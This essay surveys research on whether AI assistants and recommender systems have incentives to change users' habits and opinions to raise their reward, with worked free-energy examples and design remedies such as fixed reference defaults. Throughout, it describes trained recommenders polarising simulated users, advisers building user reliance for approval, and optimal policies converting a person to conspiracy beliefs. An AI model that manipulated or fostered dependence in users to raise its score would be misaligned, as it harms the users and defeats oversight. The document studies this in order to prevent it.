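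This shows that a preset can change people's daily behavior even when they never chose it. It doesn't show a default shift, because the plan gave the households a new financial reason to save electricity and they responded while the plan was in force. To separate habit from price, the supplier would have had to return them to their old tariff and keep measuring their electricity use.

The Afghan experiment comes closer to testing what happens when a preset is removed. After six months, the employer stopped matching contributions and asked every employee to decide whether to continue. Forty-five per cent chose to contribute, and participation was 25% higher among those who had started with the 5% preset. Since the two groups were almost equal in size, this means about 50% of the preset group contributed, compared with about 40% of the other group. The gap between the groups was 40 points while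 the preset was in place and fell to about 10 points when everyone had to choose.

Blumenstock and colleagues say the result is consistent with people forming a habit through the experience of saving. It is also consistent with people learning that they could afford to save or that they liked having savings. Employees who started with the 5% preset still had larger balances two years later, but part of that difference could be money they saved during the trial. Choosing once whether to continue a monthly deduction is also a different kind of behaviour from deciding where to go each morning.

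*Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence on repeated actions from home energy reports like those Allcott and Kessler studied. Once the reports stop, their effect declines by 10 to 20% a year, so at a constant rate half would remain after roughly three to seven years. The review interprets the remaining effect as consistent with habit, and warns that such habits are vulnerable when a change of surroundings removes their cues. It also suggests that nudges suit one-time choices better than repeated behaviour. The average effects fit this pattern (0.45 for environmental choices, 0.33 for food and 0.17 for health), but the differences between domains were not statistically reliable.

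### What a ten-point shift is worth

The four-destination example shows how much an assistant could gain from such effects. All four roads are open, the goals are equally frequent, and the traveller starts with the 85% office habit and a free-energy score of 0.408. Moving 10 percentage points of habit from the office to the other three places, split equally, raises the score by 0.061, to 0.469. That is slightly more than the 0.057 the assistant would gain by reopening the road to the friend's house.

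But a preset usually favours one option. If all 10 points go to the pool, the gain is only 0.047. The table shows both calculations for the effects reported above, unrealistically assuming that the whole change in choices becomes habit.

| Size of the shift | Where the figure comes from | Gain if spread over three places | Gain if all goes to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | Government nudges without presets | 0.010 | 0.009 |
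| 8.7 points | Nudges in academic journals | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| 10 points | Gap left after the Afghan preset ended | 0.061 | 0.047 |
| 27 points | Average preset, before correction for bias | 0.129 | 0.078 |
| 40 points | Afghan preset while in place | 0.160 | 0.084 |

The first points shifted raise the score the most. Making the habit even takes a shift of 60 points and adds 0.180, and a third of that gain comes from the first 10 points. If the whole shift goes to the pool, the gain peaks at 40 points, where the traveller is equally likely to head for the office or the pool by habit. An assistant seeking a higher score would therefore do better to vary its preset from day to day than to fill in the same new destination every morning.

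A shift of about 9 points, spread over the three places, is worth as much as reopening the road, so the assistant doesn't need a large change of habit. If a preset moves choices by 27 points, about a third of that effect would have to persist as habit. If it moves them by 40 points, a little under a quarter would be enough, and the Afghan employees retained about a quarter. No study in this literature measures how much of the effect persists for something as routine as a daily journey, so that share is the main unknown in the calculation.

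If the designer estimates the default policy from all recorded journeys, the assistant can gain from a preset even when habits never change, so it has a reason to keep the preset permanently. Filling in a field also costs the assistant almost nothing, whereas a financial incentive had to add 50% to people's savings to match the effect of the Afghan preset.

A 10-point change of habit is hard to detect in one person. Without the assistant's help, the traveller's share of journeys to the office would fall from about 57% to 46%. An auditor would need about 320 journeys from before the change and 320 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. At one journey a day, that would take most of two years. With records from several hundred users with similar habits, the auditor could detect the same shift within days, provided the assistant had stopped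 prompting them.

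## What recommender systems and AI assistants do to users' habits

An employer chooses a pension plan's preset once, but a recommender system keeps adjusting which articles, videos or posts a person sees based on that person's responses. An AI assistant can also adjust to its user's responses. Such systems could find ways of changing their users that nobody designed. To show that a system changes users because this raises its reward, a researcher would need evidence for three claims: changing users would raise the reward, a system trained on that reward learns to change them, and real users change as a result. Most studies address only one of these claims, and few measure habits.

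*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates the first two claims. The paper calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a system's performance, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden, for example because training never exposes the system to the later effects of its choices.

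### When changing the user raises the reward

Most methods for training AI systems assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the reward depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges events. The AI system's actions can change this state.

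Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He rates an exposure at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterward. If the system's reward at each step is Bob's rating at that step, the second exposure cancels the loss from the first and the third makes the total reward positive. The best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is therefore to convert him.

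Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible cognitive states, where the change from the first to the second is irreversible. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, every policy that is optimal over a long enough horizon causes the change.

An empowerment score that uses the person's current default policy has a similar structure, with p0 in place of Bob's state of mind. For the traveller with the 85% office habit, four equally frequent goals and every road open, an even habit adds 0.180 to the free-energy score on each journey. Even if the assistant lost a full point by changing the habit, which is the most the traveller can score on one journey, it would regain that point within six journeys. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because habits can revert, but the same calculation holds for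 an assistant that can maintain the new habit.

One remedy is to shorten the system's planning horizon so that it gains no reward from changing the user's habits. This removes some incentives but exposes others, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which raises engagement now but erodes the user's trust later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may not.

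The paper compares eight possible objectives for a system that can influence its users, and each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if the person would prefer the action to inaction from every cognitive state they could reach. In Bob's case, no action meets this condition, so the system can only do nothing. These are theoretical results about preferences and beliefs, and the researchers did not train a system to test them.

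Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal diagram of a news recommender to trace the same incentive. A recommendation can lead to a click and so to a reward, as the designer intends. It can also change the user's interests, which affect later clicks and rewards. If the system can get more reward through this second path, it has an incentive to change the user. They call changing the user in this way "user tampering".

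They distinguish this from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that computes its reward. A recommender's reward function only counts clicks, and the user is part of the environment, so most proposed remedies for reward tampering don't apply. In a score with a deviation cost, however, the user's habits are part of both the environment and the reward calculation, so an assistant that changes a habit also changes how its reward is calculated.

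### What trained systems do in simulation

A system may have an incentive to change its users and still never learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests of when learning algorithms learn to act on such incentives. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 points in the current round and raises it by 1 point in the next. The researchers set the learner to count only the current round, so it should defect, and standard algorithms almost always did.

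They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward had not changed. One reason is that population-based training compared learners over a longer period, in which those that happened to cooperate did better. A short horizon did not always prevent cooperation even without population-based training. A learner using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated on roughly 80 to 90% of rounds in three of five runs. Its previous choice usually matched its current one, so cooperation appeared to be rewarded immediately.

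An assistant rewarded only for today's empowerment score could come to change habits in a similar way. Suppose a developer runs several versions for a few months and keeps the one whose users score highest. If one version happened to change people's habits in a way that raised their scores, the developer would probably keep it, even though no version had planned ahead.

The same paper simulates a news recommender whose top articles raise readers' interest in their topics and attract or repel different types of reader. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers shifted faster. Usually only one type of reader remained by the end. Compared with ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy, those trained this way caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. The researchers built some change into the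 simulation, so their finding is about how fast and how far it went. They also tried rotating learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

The simulation measures click probabilities and the mix of users, neither of which is a habit in the sense of p0. But a change in the mix, like the one in the simulation, could also raise an assistant's average score. Suppose half of its users have the 85% office habit and score 0.408, and the other half have an even habit and score 0.589, for an average of 0.498. If the first group finds the assistant irritating and leaves, the average rises to 0.589, though nobody's habits or options have changed. An auditor should therefore follow the same people over time, including those who stop using the assistant.

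Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated users with different political leanings. It made 30 recommendations in a row to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its reward depended on clicks. The simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, a simplified version of an effect reported in studies of social media.

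The trained system first inferred which side a user was on. It then showed them mostly articles from the other side, which they seldom clicked. In the second half of the session, it showed them their own side's articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the same to users whose profiles were not used in training. Centrists, whom it could not effectively influence, mostly received articles that suited them from the start.

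A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had the best record, earned similar total rewards. Polarising users therefore earned little more reward than a policy that did so only by accident, yet the system converged on it in repeated training runs. An algorithm that reliably finds the policy with the highest reward can learn a harmful one even when its advantage is small.

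Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but their simulation tracks the probability of a click. A person might click more often because they like the articles more or because clicking has become routine, and the simulation does not distinguish between these causes.

### Field experiments on feeds

In 2023, the social media platform X let its users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which added some posts, hid others and changed the order. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. The researchers knew which feed each person had used before, so they could study the effects of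 switching the algorithm on and off separately. The table gives these effects as percentage-point differences from people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
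| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed any political activist account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification or on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks but deeper political identities may take much longer to change.

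The results suggest that the algorithm's effects outlast a switch back to the chronological feed, since people who had already been using the algorithm kept much the same opinions when they left it. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not move anyone onto the algorithm and then off it again. The earlier users had also not been assigned to the algorithm at random. It was X's default, and the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed may respond differently from the 76% who had been using the algorithm. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off may also be smaller than it looks. Calculations from the published intervals and p-values show that an effect of about 3 points in each direction would fit the results for both the Trump investigations and Zelensky.

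Gauthier and colleagues propose an explanation for the persistence of the opinions that doesn't require a change of habit. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts after switching it off. Following an account resembles accepting a preset, because the posts keep arriving until the user unfollows it. An experiment that also restored each person's old list of followed accounts could show whether the opinions persist without the posts.

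The outcome closest to a habit is self-reported use of X, which people gave while still on their assigned feed. The experiment doesn't show whether the algorithm promoted certain posts because they changed users in a profitable way or because people already found them engaging.

Gauthier and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. That study only switched the algorithm off, and its result is consistent with the part of the X experiment that did the same. It cannot rule out that the algorithm had already influenced users before the study began.

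Experiments with video recommendations have also found little effect on attitudes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, using an interface that imitated YouTube. They altered the recommendations to create "filter bubbles", in which people see mainly one side's videos, and "rabbit holes", in which the videos become increasingly extreme. They detected no polarising effect on attitudes from more partisan recommendations. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania. In an earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) caution that there are practical limits to how small an effect such experiments can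 detect. The results are evidence against large immediate effects on opinion, but they provide little evidence about habits that form over months.

The kind of post a feed promotes may matter more than which political side it favours. In another experiment on X, during the 2024 American election, researchers moved posts expressing hostility towards political opponents up or down the feed, and this changed users' affective polarisation. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre España said that earlier attempts to adjust people's ideological exposure, by contrast, often had little effect, but cautioned that the researchers measured only short-term effects at an unusually heated time.

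These experiments mostly compare ways of selecting content. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studies the feedback between a ranking and its users through simulations and interactive experiments, in which the ranking changed in response to the activity of hundreds of participants. It concludes that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking make extremism and polarisation worse. Those outcomes are political and can change without any change in people's routines.

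### Conversations with an AI assistant

An assistant that people consult about their own lives could influence what they do more directly than a news feed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One language model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated how severe the signs were in the rest. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

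In the study, a person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This differs from a low empowerment score because it concerns what happens to a person rather than what they are able to do. Sharma and colleagues explicitly distinguish disempowerment from changes in behaviour and from the loss of skills that no longer matter, such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS. A default shift could therefore leave someone equally or even less disempowered in this sense.

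The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 0.01%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

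The researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of actions in 0.018%, and of value judgements in none. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because they saw each conversation in isolation and a user who regrets following advice may never return to mention it.

Much of the potential for distorted actions came from requests for writing. Users asked for complete messages to partners or relatives, seemed to send them word for word, and came back for the next one. Some regretted it, saying the message "wasn't me". The study can't show whether such users also began to write differently on their own. That would be closer to the lasting similarity of ideas in the earlier experiment with students and ChatGPT.

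Some conversations contained signs of a habit. Users who relied heavily on Claude described consulting it before almost every action, in some cases asking whether to shower or eat first. But these are users' own descriptions at one point in time, so they do not show whether Claude created the habit or how long it lasted.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than average. So did interactions in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users had acted on advice and the conversation showed signs of harm, often including regret. Ratings can therefore reward harm that users don't notice, even if they discourage harm that users do notice. The rate of moderate or severe potential in this sample rose between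 late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

A developer who rewarded an assistant directly for such ratings might therefore encourage disempowerment. Developers often train a preference model to predict which responses people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses would create the same incentive. They selected 360 artificial prompts that were especially likely to produce disempowering responses, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 responses to each. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring response from sets of increasing size. A larger set gives the model's scores more influence over which response is selected, much as further training would.

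Picking from larger sets of responses did not substantially change the share of disempowering responses. The preference model therefore did not strongly reward disempowerment, although the raw ratings might suggest that it did, and it did not reliably discourage it either. The test shows which responses such a reward favours on unusual prompts. It does not show that training taught Claude to influence users, and it did not measure changes in the users themselves.

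### A growing habit of following advice

*Who's in Charge?* cannot show how reliance grows from one conversation to the next. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical model of this process, though no experiment. An AI adviser can only send messages. The person acts on them with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes after each round:

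next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If both are 5%, reliance rises from zero and levels off at 50%. Oberman describes someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, the person can't work out the route alone. Their goals are the same, but they have developed a "habit of not overruling" the assistant. The model therefore tracks a habit, unlike the studies of clicks and opinions.

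Oberman measures a person's power by what they can still guarantee, whatever the adviser says. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, a higher ε never increases this guarantee and may reduce it, for every goal the person might have. The proof assumes that when the person doesn't follow the advice, their choice doesn't depend on what the advice was. The model therefore doesn't cover a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route.

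An adviser rewarded for approval in each round gains by building reliance if it gives enough weight to future rounds. In one worked example, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, with the same reward. A developer who tested this adviser only in shorter sessions would find nothing wrong. Checking each message for its immediate effect could also miss the problem, because an adviser can build reliance with advice that doesn't change what the person does that day, such as telling the traveller to go to the office when they were going there anyway.

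Oberman finds that an external cap on influence limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose, and that resetting the interaction's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither restores what the person has already lost. The model leaves out changes in what the person wants and the decline of unused skills, and Oberman calls its equation for reliance a deliberate caricature.

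The reward in this model is approval, but the four-destination example shows that an empowerment score can also reward reliance. Suppose the traveller with the 85% office habit follows the assistant's suggestion by habit half the time, and the assistant always names the day's goal. The traveller's default policy each morning is then an equal mixture of the old habit and the suggestion:

| Traveller's situation | Free-energy score |
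|---|---|
| Old habit, no reliance | 0.408 |
| Even habit, no reliance | 0.589 |
| Old habit, 50% reliance, suggestions always right | 0.846 |
| Old habit, 50% reliance, suggestions always wrong | 0.285 |

Relying on good advice raises the score more than twice as much as an even habit does. Following the suggestion by habit on only about 11% of days raises it as much as the even habit does. An assistant that always gives good advice therefore has a strong incentive to make the traveller depend on it. But this dependence lowers the score that the traveller can count on if the advice turns bad, from 0.408 to 0.285. The usual free-energy score does not reflect this loss.

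The increase is a real benefit while the advice is good, because the traveller reaches the pool on about 96% of swimming days instead of 52.5%. The increase also depends on the assistant knowing the day's goal and on the designer letting p0 vary with the assistant's suggestions. To check whether the score depends on those suggestions, a designer can calculate it a second time without them, and a third time with the least helpful suggestions possible.

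### The missing experiment

None of these systems was rewarded for a human empowerment score with a deviation cost. The simulated recommenders were optimized for accuracy or clicks, Oberman's adviser was optimized for approval, and the feed experiments tested systems built for other purposes. These studies show that learning systems can acquire incentives to change users and that one real feed changed some opinions, but not how strongly an assistant rewarded for empowerment would pursue a default shift.

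A simulation could test this directly, using a comparison from Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering. They say that a system exploits tampering if it sometimes acts differently from a system trained the same way in a world where its actions could not affect users' preferences. A researcher could train one assistant with simulated people whose habits respond to it and another with people whose habits stay fixed, using the same score and the same roads to open for both. If the first assistant left roads closed that the second opened, and spent its effort on changing habits instead, it would be acting on the incentive.

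## Scoring against a default fixed in advance

An assistant gains nothing from changing a person's habits if the score ignores the change. A designer can arrange this by computing the score with a reference default, which is a default policy fixed in advance that the assistant cannot change. One example is the traveller with the 85% office habit, four equally frequent goals, exp(β) at 21 and the road to the friend's house closed. When the score followed the traveller's current habits, the best change of habit added 0.151 and reopening the road added 0.057. With the 85% habit as a fixed reference, changing the habit adds nothing and reopening the road still adds 0.057.

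The reference default also determines how much each option is worth, so a poor choice can send the assistant's effort to the wrong place.

### Four candidates for the reference default

The table shows how much credit an assistant would get for reopening the road under four possible references. The second row is for the case where similar people without an assistant have drifted to a 70% office habit. The third is for the case where half of all users have the 85% office habit and the other half have an even one.

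| Reference default | Office | Each other place | Credit for reopening the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's habit before the assistant arrived | 85% | 5% | 0.057 |
| Estimate of the person's habit without the assistant | 70% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Population average | 55% | 15% | 0.114 |
| Even default | 25% | 25% | 0.147 |

An even default requires no data about anyone, and no assistant can have influenced it. But it treats people as more flexible than they are, and it depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the default is even across whichever places are open, the assistant can change it by opening and closing roads. Suppose a fifth place, which serves none of the four goals, is open. Closing it raises the score from 0.529 to 0.589, although the traveller has lost an option. The designer therefore has to fix the list of places as well as the probabilities.

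A population average is harder for one assistant to shift, and it gives some probability to any place that somebody already visits, but it may fit few individuals. Reopening the road is worth 0.057 to users with the office habit and 0.147 to those with the even habit, or 0.102 on average, but the assistant gets credit for 0.114 with every user. Credit always exceeds the average gain in a mixed population, because the score rises with the logarithm of the default probability, so a blend of habits scores higher than the separate habits do on average. Someone who habitually goes to the friend's house on 85% of days would gain 0.237, more than twice the credit. A widely used assistant can also shift the average, so the designer should compute it from people who have never used the assistant.

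The person's habits before the assistant arrived are the most accurate default at first, but they go out of date when the person changes jobs or moves house. An estimate of what the habits would be without the assistant can keep up with such changes. The designer could base this estimate on a comparison group, though nobody can observe the habits a particular user would have had.

### Baselines from research on side effects

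Researchers who study side effects have debated a similar choice. They want an AI system to finish its task without needless damage, and a common method penalizes the system for the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures the difference by how much harder it has become to reach other states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve a set of other objectives, which can be chosen at random.

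Both papers compare three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the system began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the system had never acted, and the stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the system had skipped only its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested them in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, a system using either of these measures took the sushi off the belt, because the person would have changed the world irreversibly by eating it. The other two baselines avoided this. In another world, the system earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. With the inaction baseline, most versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, since it would have broken if the system had done nothing.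 Turner and colleagues had introduced the stepwise baseline to remove this incentive, and in this test it did.

The starting-state baseline corresponds to the person's habits before the assistant arrived, and the inaction baseline to an estimate of what their habits would be without it. The stepwise baseline corresponds to the habits the person would have today if the assistant had done nothing since yesterday. This last baseline works for a penalty but fails for an empowerment score. Suppose all four roads are open and on Monday the assistant finishes making the traveller's habit even. On Tuesday the traveller would have that habit whether or not the assistant had paused, so the even habit becomes the reference and the assistant gets the full 0.180 rise in score after waiting one day.

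Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a related weakness in stepwise baselines. In their example, a system must open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the system has no incentive to close the door. They recommend running the baseline from the beginning of the task instead. A habit is also a delayed effect of many small actions, which supports running the baseline from the beginning here too.

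A designer must still choose the baseline policy. Newer work such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still compares each action with a designated baseline action. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is not always a safe baseline, because a system that stops steering a car on a motorway will probably cause a crash. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years might likewise cope badly if it stopped today, so their behaviour then would be a poor guide to the habits they would have had if they had never used it. Lindner and colleagues also note that small actions can change a sensitive environment completely. Estimates of how the person would have lived without the assistant are therefore likely to become less reliable with every year of use.

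An assistant scored against a fixed default still has an incentive to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2018 that maximising empowerment would create this incentive. If the traveller's friend plans to move abroad, the score will fall by the 0.057 that comes from being able to visit, and the assistant can prevent this by discouraging the move.

### Removing the route through the person's habits

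In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explain in general terms what it means to fix a default. They call part of the world "delicate" if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example, and habits fit the description too. Their method trains a system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the designer calculates the reward it would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action.

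In the paper's simplest example, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes them. A robot trained with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the short path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

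A designer can set the delicate part's value in three ways. The most principled is to simulate how it would develop under a trusted policy, which for habits means estimating what they would be without the assistant. The designer can also assume a rule for how it normally changes, or hold it at its recorded value, as the score based on the traveller's old habit does.

For an empowerment score, the method has to exclude two ways the assistant can influence habits. The assistant can do it directly, for example by prompting the traveller, or indirectly, by opening a road that the traveller then gets used to taking. Farquhar and colleagues exclude both kinds of influence on the delicate part, which here is the traveller's habits. The assistant gets credit for making the pool reachable but not for any swimming habit that follows.

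If the designer freezes the default only in the deviation cost, the assistant can still raise the score by changing the traveller's habits, because those habits also affect what the traveller does. Suppose the designer always subtracts the old deviation cost of 0.234 but measures expected utility from the traveller's current journeys. With every road open, an even habit then raises the score from 0.408 to 0.641. This gain of 0.233 is larger than the 0.180 the assistant could gain before the designer froze anything.

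Recalculating the cost from current journeys creates the opposite problem. The traveller with an even habit now seems to be working hard to depart from the old one, and the score falls to 0.293. The assistant would then have a reason to keep the traveller in the old habit, even if the traveller wanted to change. To remove both incentives, the designer has to predict behaviour from the frozen default too and let only the available options vary. Metrics such as those of Heitzig and Potham have no separate deviation cost, so the designer would have to freeze the habits inside the model of human behaviour. In the 2026 version, that model responds to the assistant's past actions.

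Removing an AI's incentive to change a person's habits does not guarantee that the habits stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, treating users' interests as "delicate" but letting the recommender try to influence their loyalty to the service. Users' interests still changed, though less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed interests somewhat, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. The method therefore protects people only if their habits are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at the habits are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues say this is hard to prove.

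An assistant scored against a fixed default could harm an unstable habit without losing credit. Suppose it reopens the road to the friend's house in a way that happens to narrow the traveller's habit to 94% for the office and 2% for each other place. The score under the fixed default rises from 0.351 to 0.408, but the score under the traveller's new habit is only 0.328. An auditor should therefore keep measuring the current default even if the assistant's reward doesn't depend on it.

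The calculation also requires knowledge that a designer may not have. Options and habits influence each other over time, so experiments cannot isolate the effect along one route beyond a single step. A simulation can, but only with further assumptions about how the person and the world work. Heitzig and Potham suggest "counterfactual querying" for models whose predictions influence what they predict, but they mention the idea in one sentence and give no procedure. For habits, it could mean using the model to predict what the person would do by default if the assistant had never acted. This prediction could also suffer from the wishful thinking they warn about, since it would come from the same model of human behaviour.

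### What a fixed default leaves out

A fixed default gives an assistant no credit for helping with a habit that the person wants to change. If a traveller with four equally frequent goals asks for help getting out of the office routine, an even habit could be worth 0.180 to them, but the assistant gets no credit for it. If the score also penalises effort, the assistant scores higher by ignoring the request.

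The reference also undervalues options for someone who has changed. Once the traveller's habit is even, reopening the road is worth 0.147 to them, but the assistant still scores only 0.057 for it. An assistant that subtracts 0.1 from its score for the work would leave the road closed.

Updating the reference periodically would reduce these errors but restore some of the incentive. Suppose a person makes one journey a day and the assistant values each journey 1% less than the one before. If the assistant has to wait a year for the update, it values the gain from a new habit at about 2.6% of what the gain would be worth immediately. With weekly updates, the figure is 93%. A yearly update therefore removes most of the incentive for a short-sighted assistant, provided that the developer does not select between versions of the assistant over longer periods. The designer could also update the reference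 whenever the user asks. The assistant would then gain by persuading people to ask, so the request should go through a channel that the assistant does not control.

New options cause a separate problem, because opening a place that is missing from the old records earns nothing if its default probability is zero. If the friend's house is such a place, the designer can reserve some probability for it, but the value of the goal depends heavily on how much:

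| Probability reserved for the friend's house | Value of the goal of visiting the friend |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 |
| 0.05 | 0.228 |
| 0.25 | 0.589 |

With equal goal weights, a quarter of this value counts toward the overall score. A reserve of 0.01 thus gives the assistant about 0.015 for opening the road, compared with 0.057 for a reserve of 0.05. To choose the reserve, the designer could measure how often similar people head for a comparable place soon after it opens, or decide how strongly the assistant should favour new options over familiar ones. Either way, the designer must set the reserve before deployment, because an assistant that can influence the reserve can raise its own score.

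### Measuring deviation without KL divergence

The zero-probability problem comes from using KL divergence. In *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025) propose replacing it with the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. The Wasserstein distance stays finite even when the default gives an action zero probability.

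Evans and colleagues draw their evidence from an earlier experiment in which people repeatedly decided how many of 40 tokens to contribute to a shared pool. Most people changed their expected contribution by fewer than five tokens from one round to the next. KL divergence cannot represent this caution, because a move from 10 tokens to 11 counts the same as a move from 10 to 40 if the default gives 11 and 40 the same probability. They also tried reserving a small probability for every action, but the KL divergence then grew very rapidly in the early rounds.

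Contributions have a natural order, but destinations do not. For unordered actions, Evans and colleagues suggest giving every pair the same distance. Suppose that moving the whole of the traveller's probability from one place to another costs 0.8. The best achievable value for a goal is then

1 − 0.8 × (1 − p0(g))

If a new place has a default probability of zero, its goal has a value of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for a place at 5%. The zero-probability problem is gone, and the designer doesn't have to reserve any probability.

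This distance also changes the reward for shifting the default. If all four roads are open and the goals are equally frequent, the average value is 0.40 under both the 85% office habit and the even one. Each percentage point of habit that moves from the office to the pool lowers the office's value and raises the pool's by the same amount, so the assistant gains nothing by changing the habit, even without a fixed reference. This result depends on the goals being equally frequent. If the office is the goal on 85% of days and each other place on 5%, raising the office habit from 85% to 100% raises the score from 0.784 to 0.88.

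But the Wasserstein distance with equal spacing models the traveller poorly. At any cost below 1, the traveller always reaches the place they want, and at any cost above 1, they never depart from habit. As time ran short, the people in Ortega and Stocker's puzzle experiment moved towards their usual answers more gradually than this. Varying the distances between places would make the traveller's behaviour less abrupt, but the designer would have to decide how far apart the pool and the library seem to the traveller. Evans and colleagues offer the approach as groundwork and did not test it on choices like these or in a score for an assistant.

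### Empower, a method that learns from existing text

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, avoid a moving default in a different way. Their method, Empower, trains a coding assistant on text collected in advance, with no feedback from users. The method is based on effective empowerment, the information that a person's current action carries about what happens later. When a programmer types boilerplate, that information is low because the next few words are predictable. Empower trains the assistant to write such text and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

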